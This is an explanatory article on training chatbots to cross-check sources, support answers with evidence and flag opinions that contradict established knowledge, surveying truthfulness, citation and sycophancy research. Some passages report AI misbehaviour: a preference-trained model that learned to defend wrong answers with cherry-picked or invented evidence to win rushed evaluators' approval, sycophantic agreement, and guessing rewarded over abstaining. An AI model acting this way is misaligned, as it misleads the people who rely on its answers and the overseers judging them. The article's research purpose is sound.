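# Training chatbots to check several sources, require evidence and flag opinions that conflict with established knowledge

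## What the three requirements are and why ordinary training does not produce them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer typed questions in ordinary language. Behind each of them is a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that produces text one word or piece of a word at a time. People ask these systems about health, law, history and the news. Many of the answers are right, some are false, and the wording seldom shows which. Since the early 2020s researchers and developers have tried to build three requirements into chatbots:

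1. Check a factual claim against more than one source. A factual claim is any statement that evidence could show to be true or false, however somebody phrases it.
2. Give evidence for factual answers, in a form the reader can inspect.
3. Tell the user when an opinion of theirs contradicts established knowledge, meaning findings on which the relevant experts agree because of the evidence.

All three requirements can apply to a single message. Suppose a user writes: "Do microwave ovens destroy the nutrients in food? A health site I follow says that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. And I think schools should pay for brain training, since we only use ten percent of our brains."

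The microwave question is a plain request for a fact. A good reply would be that microwaving usually leaves nutrients intact, with a supporting passage such as one explaining that boiling carrots can remove more of their nutrients, which leach into the water. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system trained to attach quotations to its answers. GopherCite gave nearly this reply to a very similar question, but it quoted only one article. A chatbot that meets all three requirements would have looked for another.

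The claim about knuckles and arthritis cites a health site. The chatbot should open the site to confirm that the claim is there, then look for sources that did not take it from that site. It would soon find a contradiction, because *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test built around popular misconceptions, counts the claim as false. If the search found only the health site, the chatbot should say that the claim rests on one source and remains unconfirmed.

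The user may hold any view on school spending, but this opinion includes a false factual claim, that people use only ten percent of their brains. If most of the brain sat idle, most brain injuries would have no noticeable effect. The chatbot would point this out and add that there may be other reasons to pay for brain training, without lecturing the user on school budgets.

### Predicting text

Developers build a chatbot's model in stages, and none of the usual stages requires that reply. In the first stage, pretraining, they run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to each next word. They do this by minimising the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to a text x. The formula does not take into account whether the text is true, so if many people write that a broken mirror brings bad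 luck, a model that predicts text well has to treat that sentence as likely.

Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has high likelihood given the training text. They wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong and tested GPT-3 and other models of the time on them. The best model avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models were less truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model sixty times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave the true but useless answer that you smash a mirror, while the largest gave the false answer that you will have seven years of bad luck.

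Those models are five years old. Their successors receive further training, which reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). But text prediction itself still has the weakness. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved intermediate versions of OLMo3, a recent model whose developers publish all of them. They gave each version some obviously true and obviously false statements with the correct labels, then tested it on statements where plausibility misleads, such as the true statement that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. As pretraining continued, the model did not steadily get better at this, but switched back and forth between judging statements by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true.

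Language models filter out some errors in their training text but not others. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this in a controlled experiment, training small models on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the mistakes were random, the 86-million-parameter model gave it 59.0%, so it partly filtered them out. When the mistakes all followed one consistent false rule, the share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size (it fell below 50% because of the length of the answers). A popular misconception looks more like the consistent rule, since people repeat it in much the same form. The analogy is limited, because these were tiny models doing school mathematics, and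 they did favour the correct solution over one false rule of a different construction, for reasons Krestnikov could not determine.

Learning to predict text does push a model somewhat towards distinguishing truth from falsehood. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that false statements cluster. In a corpus of annotated news articles, two event descriptions from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that tracks whether a document is unreliable can therefore predict the rest of it better. But a modest volume of consistent text can override what a model learns this way. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), training on roughly 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents was typically enough to make a model assert a false claim.

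Clean text would not be enough either. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model fitted to error-free text still produces errors, by linking generation to a yes/no task: given a candidate answer, decide whether it is valid. Leaving out correction terms, their bound is

error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × error rate on the yes/no task.

When facts follow no pattern, as with the birthdays of obscure people, nothing in the training text helps with the yes/no task, and the model outputs plausible dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, we should expect the model to answer at least 20% of birthday questions falsely. A model could avoid false answers by abstaining (declining to answer when the evidence is insufficient), but pretraining gives it no general reason to do so.

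### Example answers and human ratings

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it with more next-word training on a smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. This rewards resemblance to the examples, and a justification can resemble a good one even if the evidence does not support it.

Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, fine-tuned several models on worked heart diagnoses, then scored whether the diagnoses were right and how far the patient's record supported the reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, the accuracy score rose from 37.0 to 49.1 while average support fell from 45.3 to 34.8. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model's answers more accurate but less well supported, though it doesn't always do so. Both scores rose for the somewhat larger Llama-3.1-8B, and both fell for Llama-3.3-70B.

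Developers next train the chatbot on human preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot's model to increase a number called the reward. In this case, the reward is the reward model's score. Raters usually have little time and no answer key, so the score reflects what looks right to them.

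*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of preference training on a model that read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer. After training, they approved the model's answers more often (by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model), while correctness barely changed. With the reward model made for the task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, an especially bad outcome for anyone who wants evidence with every answer. The model was small and the evaluators were rushed, but much preference data also comes from rushed evaluators.

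The evidence that raters reward agreement, and so make chatbots sycophantic, is weaker than people often assume. A sycophantic chatbot moves towards a user's stated view without any reason that bears on its truth. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large preference datasets. For each, it took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The gaps were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common outcome in all three. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. There were exceptions, and the results depended heavily on who did the rating and under what instructions. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap reached 23.4 points among voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website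 for comparing models, against −2.3 in a dataset that sampled annotators across five countries.

In *Search Arena* (2025), users comparing web-search chatbots favoured answers with more citations and gave irrelevant citations nearly as much credit (a coefficient of 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). Training on those votes would teach a model to add links. Yet *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, reports a clear preference for correctly attributed citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges preferred fewer but more diverse citations and penalised answers whose inline citations did not match the reference list.

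### Computed rewards

Developers can also compute the reward without a human rater, by comparing the answer with a reference, running a test or using another model to grade it. A common procedure called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A computed reward doesn't depend on a hurried evaluator, but it trains the model toward whatever the formula measures.

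The simplest grading formula gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores higher however small p is. Kalai and colleagues found this kind of grading in nine of ten popular benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models. They propose deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, with the threshold t stated in the question. A guess then earns p − (1−p)·t/(1−t) points on average, which is positive only if p exceeds t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 80% sure scores higher by abstaining.

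A reward for correct answers also doesn't depend on whether evidence supports them. In Tamo and colleagues' medical test, the patient's record clearly supported only 40.2% of the correct diagnoses from GPT-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, before any further training. A reward for correct diagnoses would give full credit to the other 59.8% as well.

When another model does the grading, its instructions can work against the requirements. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values that seemed likely to make a grader favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and used GRPO to train a small model on grading rules that emphasised them. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the rules de-emphasised those values. The effect was modest even though the values had been chosen to produce it, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement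 in some cases and reduced it in others.

### Retrieval

Retrieval means fetching documents from a search engine or database and adding them to the model's input. This gives the model recent and specific material without changing its parameters. Most large chatbots now offer it.

Retrieval has no rule for judging the documents it returns. Menick and colleagues acknowledged that GopherCite passed search results to the model regardless of their source. The model also doesn't have to use the documents. Tamo and colleagues describe retrieval as "a soft prompt rather than a constraint", meaning that when the documents conflict with what a model learned in training, it often repeats what it learned.

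Current products cite many sources. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) counted an average of 12.6 citations per question for ChatGPT, 10.4 for Google's AI search and 52.2 for Grok, and cautions that repeated citation does not establish that a source is trustworthy. Fifty-two links would not settle the knuckle question if most of the linked pages had copied the same health site.

### Instruction, checking step or training

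Since the usual stages do not produce the three requirements, somebody has to add them, and there are three places to do it.

The easiest method to use is an instruction, text that the developer or the user puts in front of the model. The product-style prompt in *CITECHOICE* (2026) requires the model to cite every factual sentence and, if the sources are insufficient, to state what is missing instead of guessing. Instructions do change answers, but not always as intended. When Lin and colleagues varied the prompt for GPT-3, the share of truthful answers changed significantly, but the share that were both true and informative did not. An answer of "no comment" counts as truthful, so the prompt had mostly made the model more cautious. When users must supply the instruction themselves, those who trust the chatbot without question are unlikely to do so. Science-Based Medicine, a website on medicine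 and pseudoscience, notes that users can tell a chatbot to be sceptical, but that outcomes then vary wildly with their habits.

A checking step outside the model uses a verifier, which may be another language model, to compare a claim with evidence and return a verdict. This step can block or replace a bad answer, but it does not change the model that wrote it. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), three open models with no training for the task receive a scientific claim and five retrieved sentences, and must classify the evidence as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not settling it. The wording of such a step matters a good deal. *LLMpedia* (2026) includes an explicit rule that a claim never counts as refuted just because the evidence does not mention it, because without this rule a naive verifier marks too many claims as false.

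Training changes the model's parameters, so the behaviour can persist without a written instruction or a running verifier. Each experiment has to show whether the behaviour carries over to questions unlike those in training.

A reward model's effect can depend on where in a system it is used, which a single score for the whole system would not show. Menick and colleagues used one reward model both to train GopherCite and to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. The version trained by reinforcement learning was clearly better than the one fine-tuned on examples without that selection, but the fine-tuned version did better on short factual questions once selection was added. This may be because reinforcement learning had made the candidates too alike for selection to help.

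So a result about any of the three requirements means little without knowing where the researchers imposed it. A high score with a verifier running is no evidence about the model alone, and a failure under a one-line instruction does not show that training would fail. Inputs can also work against training. Without changing the parameters of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, and inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points. To learn whether a model trained to disagree with users would resist this effect, researchers would have to test it with the profile in place.

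## Separating factual claims from opinions

A chatbot can check, support or correct only factual claims, so all three requirements depend on finding those claims in what people write. People often mix factual claims with opinions in one sentence, or phrase one as the other. They also call several kinds of statement "opinions", and a chatbot should treat each kind differently.

A value judgement is a statement that something is good or bad, or that somebody should or should not do it, such as "Schools should pay for brain training." Evidence is relevant to this judgement, because a trial could show that the training does nothing, but evidence can't settle it without some standard for what schools should spend money on. A matter of taste depends only on what a person likes. If one person enjoys coriander and another finds it disgusting, neither is mistaken.

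A prediction is a factual claim about the future. Events will eventually show whether it is true, and until then evidence can only make it more or less likely. Astronomers are close to certain that a total solar eclipse will cross Luxor in August 2027, while nobody can say much about who will win an election in 2040.

People also word factual beliefs as opinions, as in "I think vaccines cause autism." The "I think" may express doubt or politeness, but the claim is still factual. Researchers can compare autism rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated children, and large studies that did so found no link. One test is to delete "I think" and ask what observation would show that the rest is false. If someone thinks coriander is disgusting, the only thing to observe is that person's own reaction.

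*What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) applies a similar rule to questions. It instructs a language model to label a question subjective if the question asks for a judgement of taste or value without giving criteria, so that the answer depends on preferences. Under this rule, "Which smartphone is the best right now?" is subjective, but a question about the battery capacity of an iPhone 13 is not. Adding a criterion can change the label, since "Which smartphone has the longest battery life?" has a factual answer.

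Some sentences are harder to classify:

- "I feel like crime has gone up in my city." The speaker knows best what they feel, but the sentence also contains a factual claim about crime, which police records and victim surveys can test.
- "Nuclear power is too dangerous." How many people nuclear accidents have killed is a factual matter. The word "too" adds a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable.
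- "Coriander tastes like soap." This is a report of one person's perception. "Coriander tastes like soap to some people" is a factual claim, and a true one.
- "The new law will take health insurance away from poor families." What the law permits is a factual question that a lawyer could answer today. What officials will do with it is a prediction.
- "Mozart was a better composer than Salieri." Most musicians would agree, but this is still a value judgement, because their agreement depends on shared standards for music.
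- "Aliens have visited Earth." This is a factual claim, however much people enjoy debating it. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless uses it in a test of stance-taking, alongside debatable social issues.

### Sorting claims by their wording

Software that separates fact from opinion often relies on wording, which makes its results easy to misread. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) collected 61,514 claims that professional fact-checkers had already rated. The claims were made in 30 languages between 2007 and 2024. The researchers asked five models, all since superseded, to label each claim true or false, or to give no verdict. They also used GPT-3.5 to sort the claims by type, and it classed 60% as opinions and 40% as facts.

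All five models were more accurate on the "opinions" than on the "facts". GPT-4o, the best of them, scored 78.8% and 64.8% respectively. The gap ranged from about 10 percentage points for the smaller Llama 3.1 model to about 19 for GPT-3.5.

This does not mean that models handle opinions better than facts, because GPT-3.5 was told to classify each claim by how the text framed it. Fact-checkers had rated all the claims, so nearly all were factual in the sense used here. For example, GPT-3.5 labelled as "opinion" a German claim that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and so came from a laboratory. Saju and colleagues reviewed 50 of the labels by hand and accepted 48, but they were also judging how the claims were worded.

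The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording either. The two groups contained different claims, so the "facts" may have been harder to check. For GPT-3.5, the gap remained after a statistical analysis accounted for several other features of the claims. But the study didn't give the models the same claim in both wordings, and Saju and colleagues suggest an experiment as the next step. GPT-4o also gave no verdict on 43% of the claims, so its overall accuracy of 73.3% can only refer to the rest.

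Classifiers that detect subjective language have a related limit, since a subjective sentence can also make a factual claim. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that highlights subjective sentences in news articles. Its classifier has an F1 score of 0.78 in English, 0.87 in Turkish and 0.74 in German. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of subjective sentences the classifier finds with the share of its highlights that are correct. Highlighting can warn a reader about an article's tone, but a chatbot that skipped the highlighted sentences when checking facts could miss false claims in them.

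Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested four model families on three datasets of questions with fixed answers and three of questions about opinions or values. They varied the wording, framing and format of each question and measured whether the answer stayed the same. The results depended on the model, the dataset and the kind of change. The study did not ask models to tell the two kinds of question apart, and a model could give very stable answers without recognising which questions have a factual answer.

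### Splitting an answer into atomic claims

One sentence can contain a true claim, a false claim and a value judgement, so a single verdict on a whole answer hides a lot. Checking systems therefore often break an answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that somebody can check by themselves. A language model usually does this in three steps:

1. Split each sentence into separate statements.
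2. Restore the context that each statement lost, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. Drop the statements that no evidence could settle.

A verifier then marks each remaining claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, and developers can compute a score or a training reward from the verdicts.

Suppose a chatbot writes: "Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. She won the chemistry prize in 1911, becoming the first person to win two Nobel Prizes. Lord Kelvin had suggested that radium was not an element, but she and André Debierne isolated it as a metal in 1910. No scientist has been more inspiring."

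The opening sentence can stand as it is. The last sentence should be cut because it gives no criterion for "inspiring". The table shows how to separate fact from opinion in the other statements, and how a careless split changes the verdict on each.

| Words in the answer | Good atomic claim | Bad atomic claim |
|---|---|---|
| "She won a second one in 1911, for chemistry" | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. (Supported) | Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911. (Refuted) |
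| "was the first person to win two" | Marie Curie was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes. (Supported) | Marie Curie was the first person to win a Nobel Prize. (Refuted) |
| "Lord Kelvin had suggested that radium was not an element" | Lord Kelvin suggested that radium was not an element. (Supported) | Radium is not an element. (Refuted) |
| "she and André Debierne isolated it as a metal in 1910" | Marie Curie and André Debierne isolated radium as a metal in 1910. (Supported) | She isolated it in 1910. (Not enough evidence) |

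The answer is correct throughout, yet the bad split produces three refuted claims and one that nobody can check.

The mistake about Kelvin is easy to make. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that "X said that p" and "X knows that p" differ in how strongly they commit a speaker to p. It cites a 2019 experiment in which Ross and Pavlick tested 137 verbs and found that people and BERT, an early language model, tended to treat whatever followed the verb as true.

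A bad split can also hide an error. "My aunt cracked her knuckles for years and got arthritis because of it" might become two claims, that the aunt cracked her knuckles and that she got arthritis. Both may be true, but the split leaves out the doubtful claim that the cracking caused the arthritis. Similarly, if the system discards the user's whole sentence about brain training as an opinion, nobody checks the ten-percent claim inside it.

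Many factual claims remain unresolved even after they are carefully separated from opinions. *LLMpedia* used Wikipedia and a selection of web pages to check atomic claims from encyclopedia articles that models had written from memory. In a random sample, 68.4% of the claims were true and 30.5% had insufficient evidence, which leaves about 1% refuted. The unresolved claims could be obscure facts or plausible inventions. A verifier limited to "true" and "false" would have had to guess on almost a third of the sample.

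### Questions built on a false claim

A user can also convey a factual claim without stating it. Someone who asks "Which exercises activate the unused ninety percent of my brain?" assumes that ninety percent is unused, and anyone who answers by listing exercises accepts that claim. Linguists call such a claim a presupposition. To catch a false one, the chatbot has to extract the claims in the question as well as those in its own answer. Otherwise it could recommend crossword puzzles, describe them accurately, and leave the user's misconception uncorrected.

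CREPE, a dataset that Yu and colleagues published in 2023, was an early test of whether systems could answer questions with false presuppositions. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) lists it among the studies in which even models trained for the task had trouble identifying and refuting such presuppositions. It also describes a 2024 study of health questions, in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly.

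*Cancer-Myth* (2025) began with questions from real cancer patients. Three cancer physicians found the models' answers generally accurate, with GPT-4-Turbo scoring 4.13 out of 5, but the models often failed to address false assumptions in the questions. The researchers then built a set of 585 expert-verified cancer questions, each containing a false assumption. None of the models tested, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, corrected more than 30% of these assumptions. Methods that let a model work through a medical question in several steps did not solve the problem. Because the set was designed to expose failures, the 30% figure does not estimate how models would perform on ordinary patients' questions. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested.

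More recent evidence suggests that current models still let false claims pass when nobody asks about them directly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, using false statements made from wrong answers in multiple-choice exams. Some prompts were direct questions about whether a statement was true. In others, a student asked for study resources related to the statement, or a professor asked for academic papers on it.

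Models generally pushed back less when the statement came inside a request, although the gap was small for two Qwen 3.5 models. Overall, 65.3% of the responses to these requests contained some pushback. The same models could often reject the statement when asked about it directly, which suggests that many of the failures did not come from missing knowledge. Models also pushed back less on a statement attributed to a textbook than on one attributed to a friend.

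These rates depend on what counts as a correction. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), the grading model gives a point for any explicit or implicit challenge to the false assumption, including an appropriate reframing of the question. *Pushback in a Haystack* instead labels individual phrases, and found that 29.4% of responses to requests mixed pushback with affirmation. A grader that gives one point or none could score such a response the same as a plain correction.

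Checking every presupposition can make a chatbot's answers worse. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) warns that checking presuppositions unreliably degrades performance on general questions. Most questions people ask rest on true assumptions, and a chatbot that wrongly disputes those will give worse answers than one that never checks.

### Acknowledging a belief and endorsing it

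When a user writes "I believe that humans use only ten percent of their brains", the sentence contains one factual claim about brains and another about what the user believes. A good chatbot would acknowledge that the user holds this belief without endorsing it as true.

Models have had surprising trouble separating what a user believes from what is true. In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), biomedical data scientist James Zou says that if he tells ChatGPT what fraction of the brain he believes people use, and then asks it what he believes, it explains that the idea is a myth and won't acknowledge that he believes it. A tutor or doctor needs to know what a student or patient believes, especially when the belief is wrong.

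Zou co-wrote *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), which tested 15 models on a benchmark called KaBLE. A journal version published in November 2025 tested 24. The benchmark starts from 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, half true and half altered to be false, and puts each into 13 tasks. In some tasks the model must judge whether the sentence is true, and in others whether a speaker or a third person, such as Mary, believes it. Some tasks also use nested statements, such as "James knows that Mary knows" something.

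The hardest belief task was "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release on the journal version, models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. The newer models were about 91% accurate at judging whether the sentences themselves were true, for both true and false sentences.

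Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, gives further figures from the journal version. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and that of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Newer models correctly attributed false beliefs to other people 95% of the time, but to the user only 62.6% of the time. They could evidently represent a false belief, so something about the user's "I believe" caused the additional errors.

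In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated this task with ten open-weight models and 18 expressions, such as "I believe". With that phrase, accuracy was 28 percentage points lower on false claims than on true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher on false claims. They argue that this happens because the models often answer whether the claim is true when asked whether the user believes it.

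To test this, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that either forbade or required fact-checking. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", average accuracy on false claims was 48.3% without the instruction. Forbidding fact-checking raised it to 80.7%, and requiring it lowered accuracy to 37.2%. So the models were much better able to acknowledge false beliefs than their original scores suggested. However, all ten models were open-weight, and closed models may behave differently.

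Forbidding fact-checking would be a poor remedy for a chatbot that is supposed to correct false claims. Nguyen and Salim warn that this instruction could suppress legitimate corrections. The test is also stricter than conversation because it allows only the answers "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". In a normal reply, the chatbot can say both that the user believes the ten-percent claim and that it is false.

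There is some evidence that developers can make chatbots better at acknowledging false beliefs without making them much worse at fact-checking. Nguyen and Salim reduced how strongly Llama 3.1 8B drew on the words of the claim while generating an answer. Its accuracy in acknowledging false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy in recognising the same kind of statement as false fell from 83% to 80%. The method had smaller, mixed or no effects in the other nine models.

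## When a cited source supports a claim

After a system has picked out a factual claim, it can attach a source, usually as a link or a numbered marker at the end of the sentence. The source counts as evidence only if it supports the claim. Researchers had to define "supports" before they could measure how often cited sources do this.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A source P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s." In the paper's example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The paragraph supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, even though it doesn't give his age, because a reader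 can work it out from the two dates.

As with atomic claims, the evaluator must first restore any missing context, such as who "he" is in "He was 25 years old". The date of the answer matters too, because "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true today but was false in 2010. The definition also doesn't specify how confident the reader must be, so strict and lenient evaluators can score the same answer differently.

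AIS is close to the older notion of textual entailment, in which a text entails a statement if someone reading the text would infer that the statement is most likely true. The two tests usually agree, and automated audits often use an entailment check in place of a human reader. But an entailment check compares two finished pieces of text, so someone has to restore any missing context first, a step that AIS includes in its definition.

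### Does the source exist, and did the model use it?

Neither test shows that the source is right. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the quality of sources to other measures. Suppose a chatbot writes that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, and links to the health site from the earlier example. There are four separate things to ask about that link:

1. Does the source exist? A model can produce a plausible web address that leads nowhere.
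2. Does the source support the claim? If the health site really makes the claim about knuckles, it does.
3. Is the claim true? It is not, even though the link works and the page supports it.
4. Did the model use the source? It may have answered from what it learned in training and attached a matching page afterwards. A citation is faithful if the model relied on the source for the claim.

Faithfulness is the hardest to establish, because a reader sees only the finished answer. One test is to change the relevant fact on the cited page and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't rely on that page.

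Search logs give weaker evidence, but they cover real use. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 613 people donated their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek, including the search results behind the answers. The researchers also ran models from the same companies on 1,000 prompts. They split the answers into individual claims and checked whether the retrieved pages supported each one. The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30–46% of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims had support only in retrieved pages that the answer didn't cite. At least 15–20% had no support in any retrieved page.

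These figures show that the links in an answer are an incomplete record of the material the model retrieved. They can't establish where the model got a particular claim, since it may have learned the same fact in training. Claims that no retrieved page supported received the lowest scores for factual accuracy.

### Hard cases

A cherry-picked quotation can pass the AIS test. Suppose a page reads, "Two small early trials found that the supplement helped. Four larger trials found no benefit." A chatbot cites the page for the claim that the supplement helps, and quotes only the first sentence. AIS allows P to be a single sentence, so a lenient reader might accept the claim, though someone who read the whole page would not. An evaluator therefore needs enough of the surrounding text to see what the author concluded. The surrounding text still won't show whether the chatbot chose one favourable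 page and ignored ten others.

A negative claim needs a source that addresses it. If a chatbot writes that nobody has tested a supplement in children, a page that doesn't mention children doesn't support this, because its author may have left those trials out. A review whose authors searched for such trials and found none would support the claim. "There is no evidence that it harms children" does not support "it is safe for children", since researchers may never have looked for harm.

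Some statistics can be supported only by several documents together. Rashkin and colleagues give the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and ask whether this supports a total of 558 minutes for the trilogy. The addition is correct, but the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three times refer to the cinema versions. If each running time came from a different page, a verifier that checks one page at a time would wrongly reject the total, even though the three pages together would support it.

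A source can also report a claim only to reject it. A fact-checking article headed "Does cracking your knuckles give you arthritis?" contains nearly every word of the false claim, so a search for matching words would rank it highly. But the article refutes the claim, so a chatbot would be wrong to cite it as support.

### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures for scoring whole answers. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one statement and include every statement about the outside world, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic."

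Suppose a chatbot gives this five-sentence answer about the Eiffel Tower, with six citations:

| Statement | Citations | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. | A history page with this date, and a hotel page without it | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It is 330 metres tall and has 1,665 steps. | One page with the height, and another with the number of steps | Yes, by the two pages together | 2 of 2 |
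| Gustave Eiffel's company built it. | An encyclopedia article with this information | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It gets slightly taller in hot weather. | A page about repainting the tower | No | 0 of 1 |
| Millions of people visit it every year. | None | No | – |

Citations fully support three of the five statements, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six citations support their statement, so precision is 4/6, or about 67%. All five statements are true, which shows that neither score measures accuracy.

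The second row depends on the rule that a citation supporting only part of a statement counts towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. If the chatbot had not cited the page about the steps, the page about the height would not count, and recall and precision would both fall to 2/5.

A badly cited answer can still have high recall or high precision. As Liu and colleagues point out, a chatbot that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall but low precision. One that attached a single good citation to a long answer would have perfect precision but very low recall. Liu and colleagues therefore also report an F1 score, which combines the two and is 0.63 in this example.

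### Audits of deployed assistants

Liu and colleagues used these measures to audit four search assistants in early 2023: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They put 1,450 queries to each system and had people judge the results. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. The systems with more precise citations tended to produce answers that people found less useful. Liu and colleagues suspected that these systems copied more text from their sources, and that copied text was easy to support but not always relevant. The pattern is weak evidence because it comes from only four systems.

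In March 2025 Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested a simpler skill, identifying a news article from an excerpt. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes how the researchers took excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked eight AI search tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace to the original within its first three results. Even so, the tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, according to Fortune (2025), with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Some tools invented links or cited copies of articles on other sites. The test measured how well the tools could find a known source, but not whether the sources they choose support their answers.

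In an October 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 complete answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers.

Chatbots have since become quite accurate on some news questions. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six of them 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC reports from the same day, and the best systems answered more than 90% correctly. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI research, reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6%, but that accuracy fell sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong.

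More accurate answers do not necessarily come with better citations. At the request of the New York Times, Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. The test used 4,326 searches based on short factual questions with known answers. After Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to Search Engine Land. But the share of correct overviews whose linked pages did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%, The Decoder reports. With Gemini 3, 39% of all overviews were both correct and fully supported.

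The 39% figure partly reflects a demanding standard. An overview counted as correct if it answered the question, but as fully supported only if the sources backed every claim in it. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of being supported, an overview with ten claims would be fully supported only about 35% of the time. The linked sources supported 67% of individual claims.

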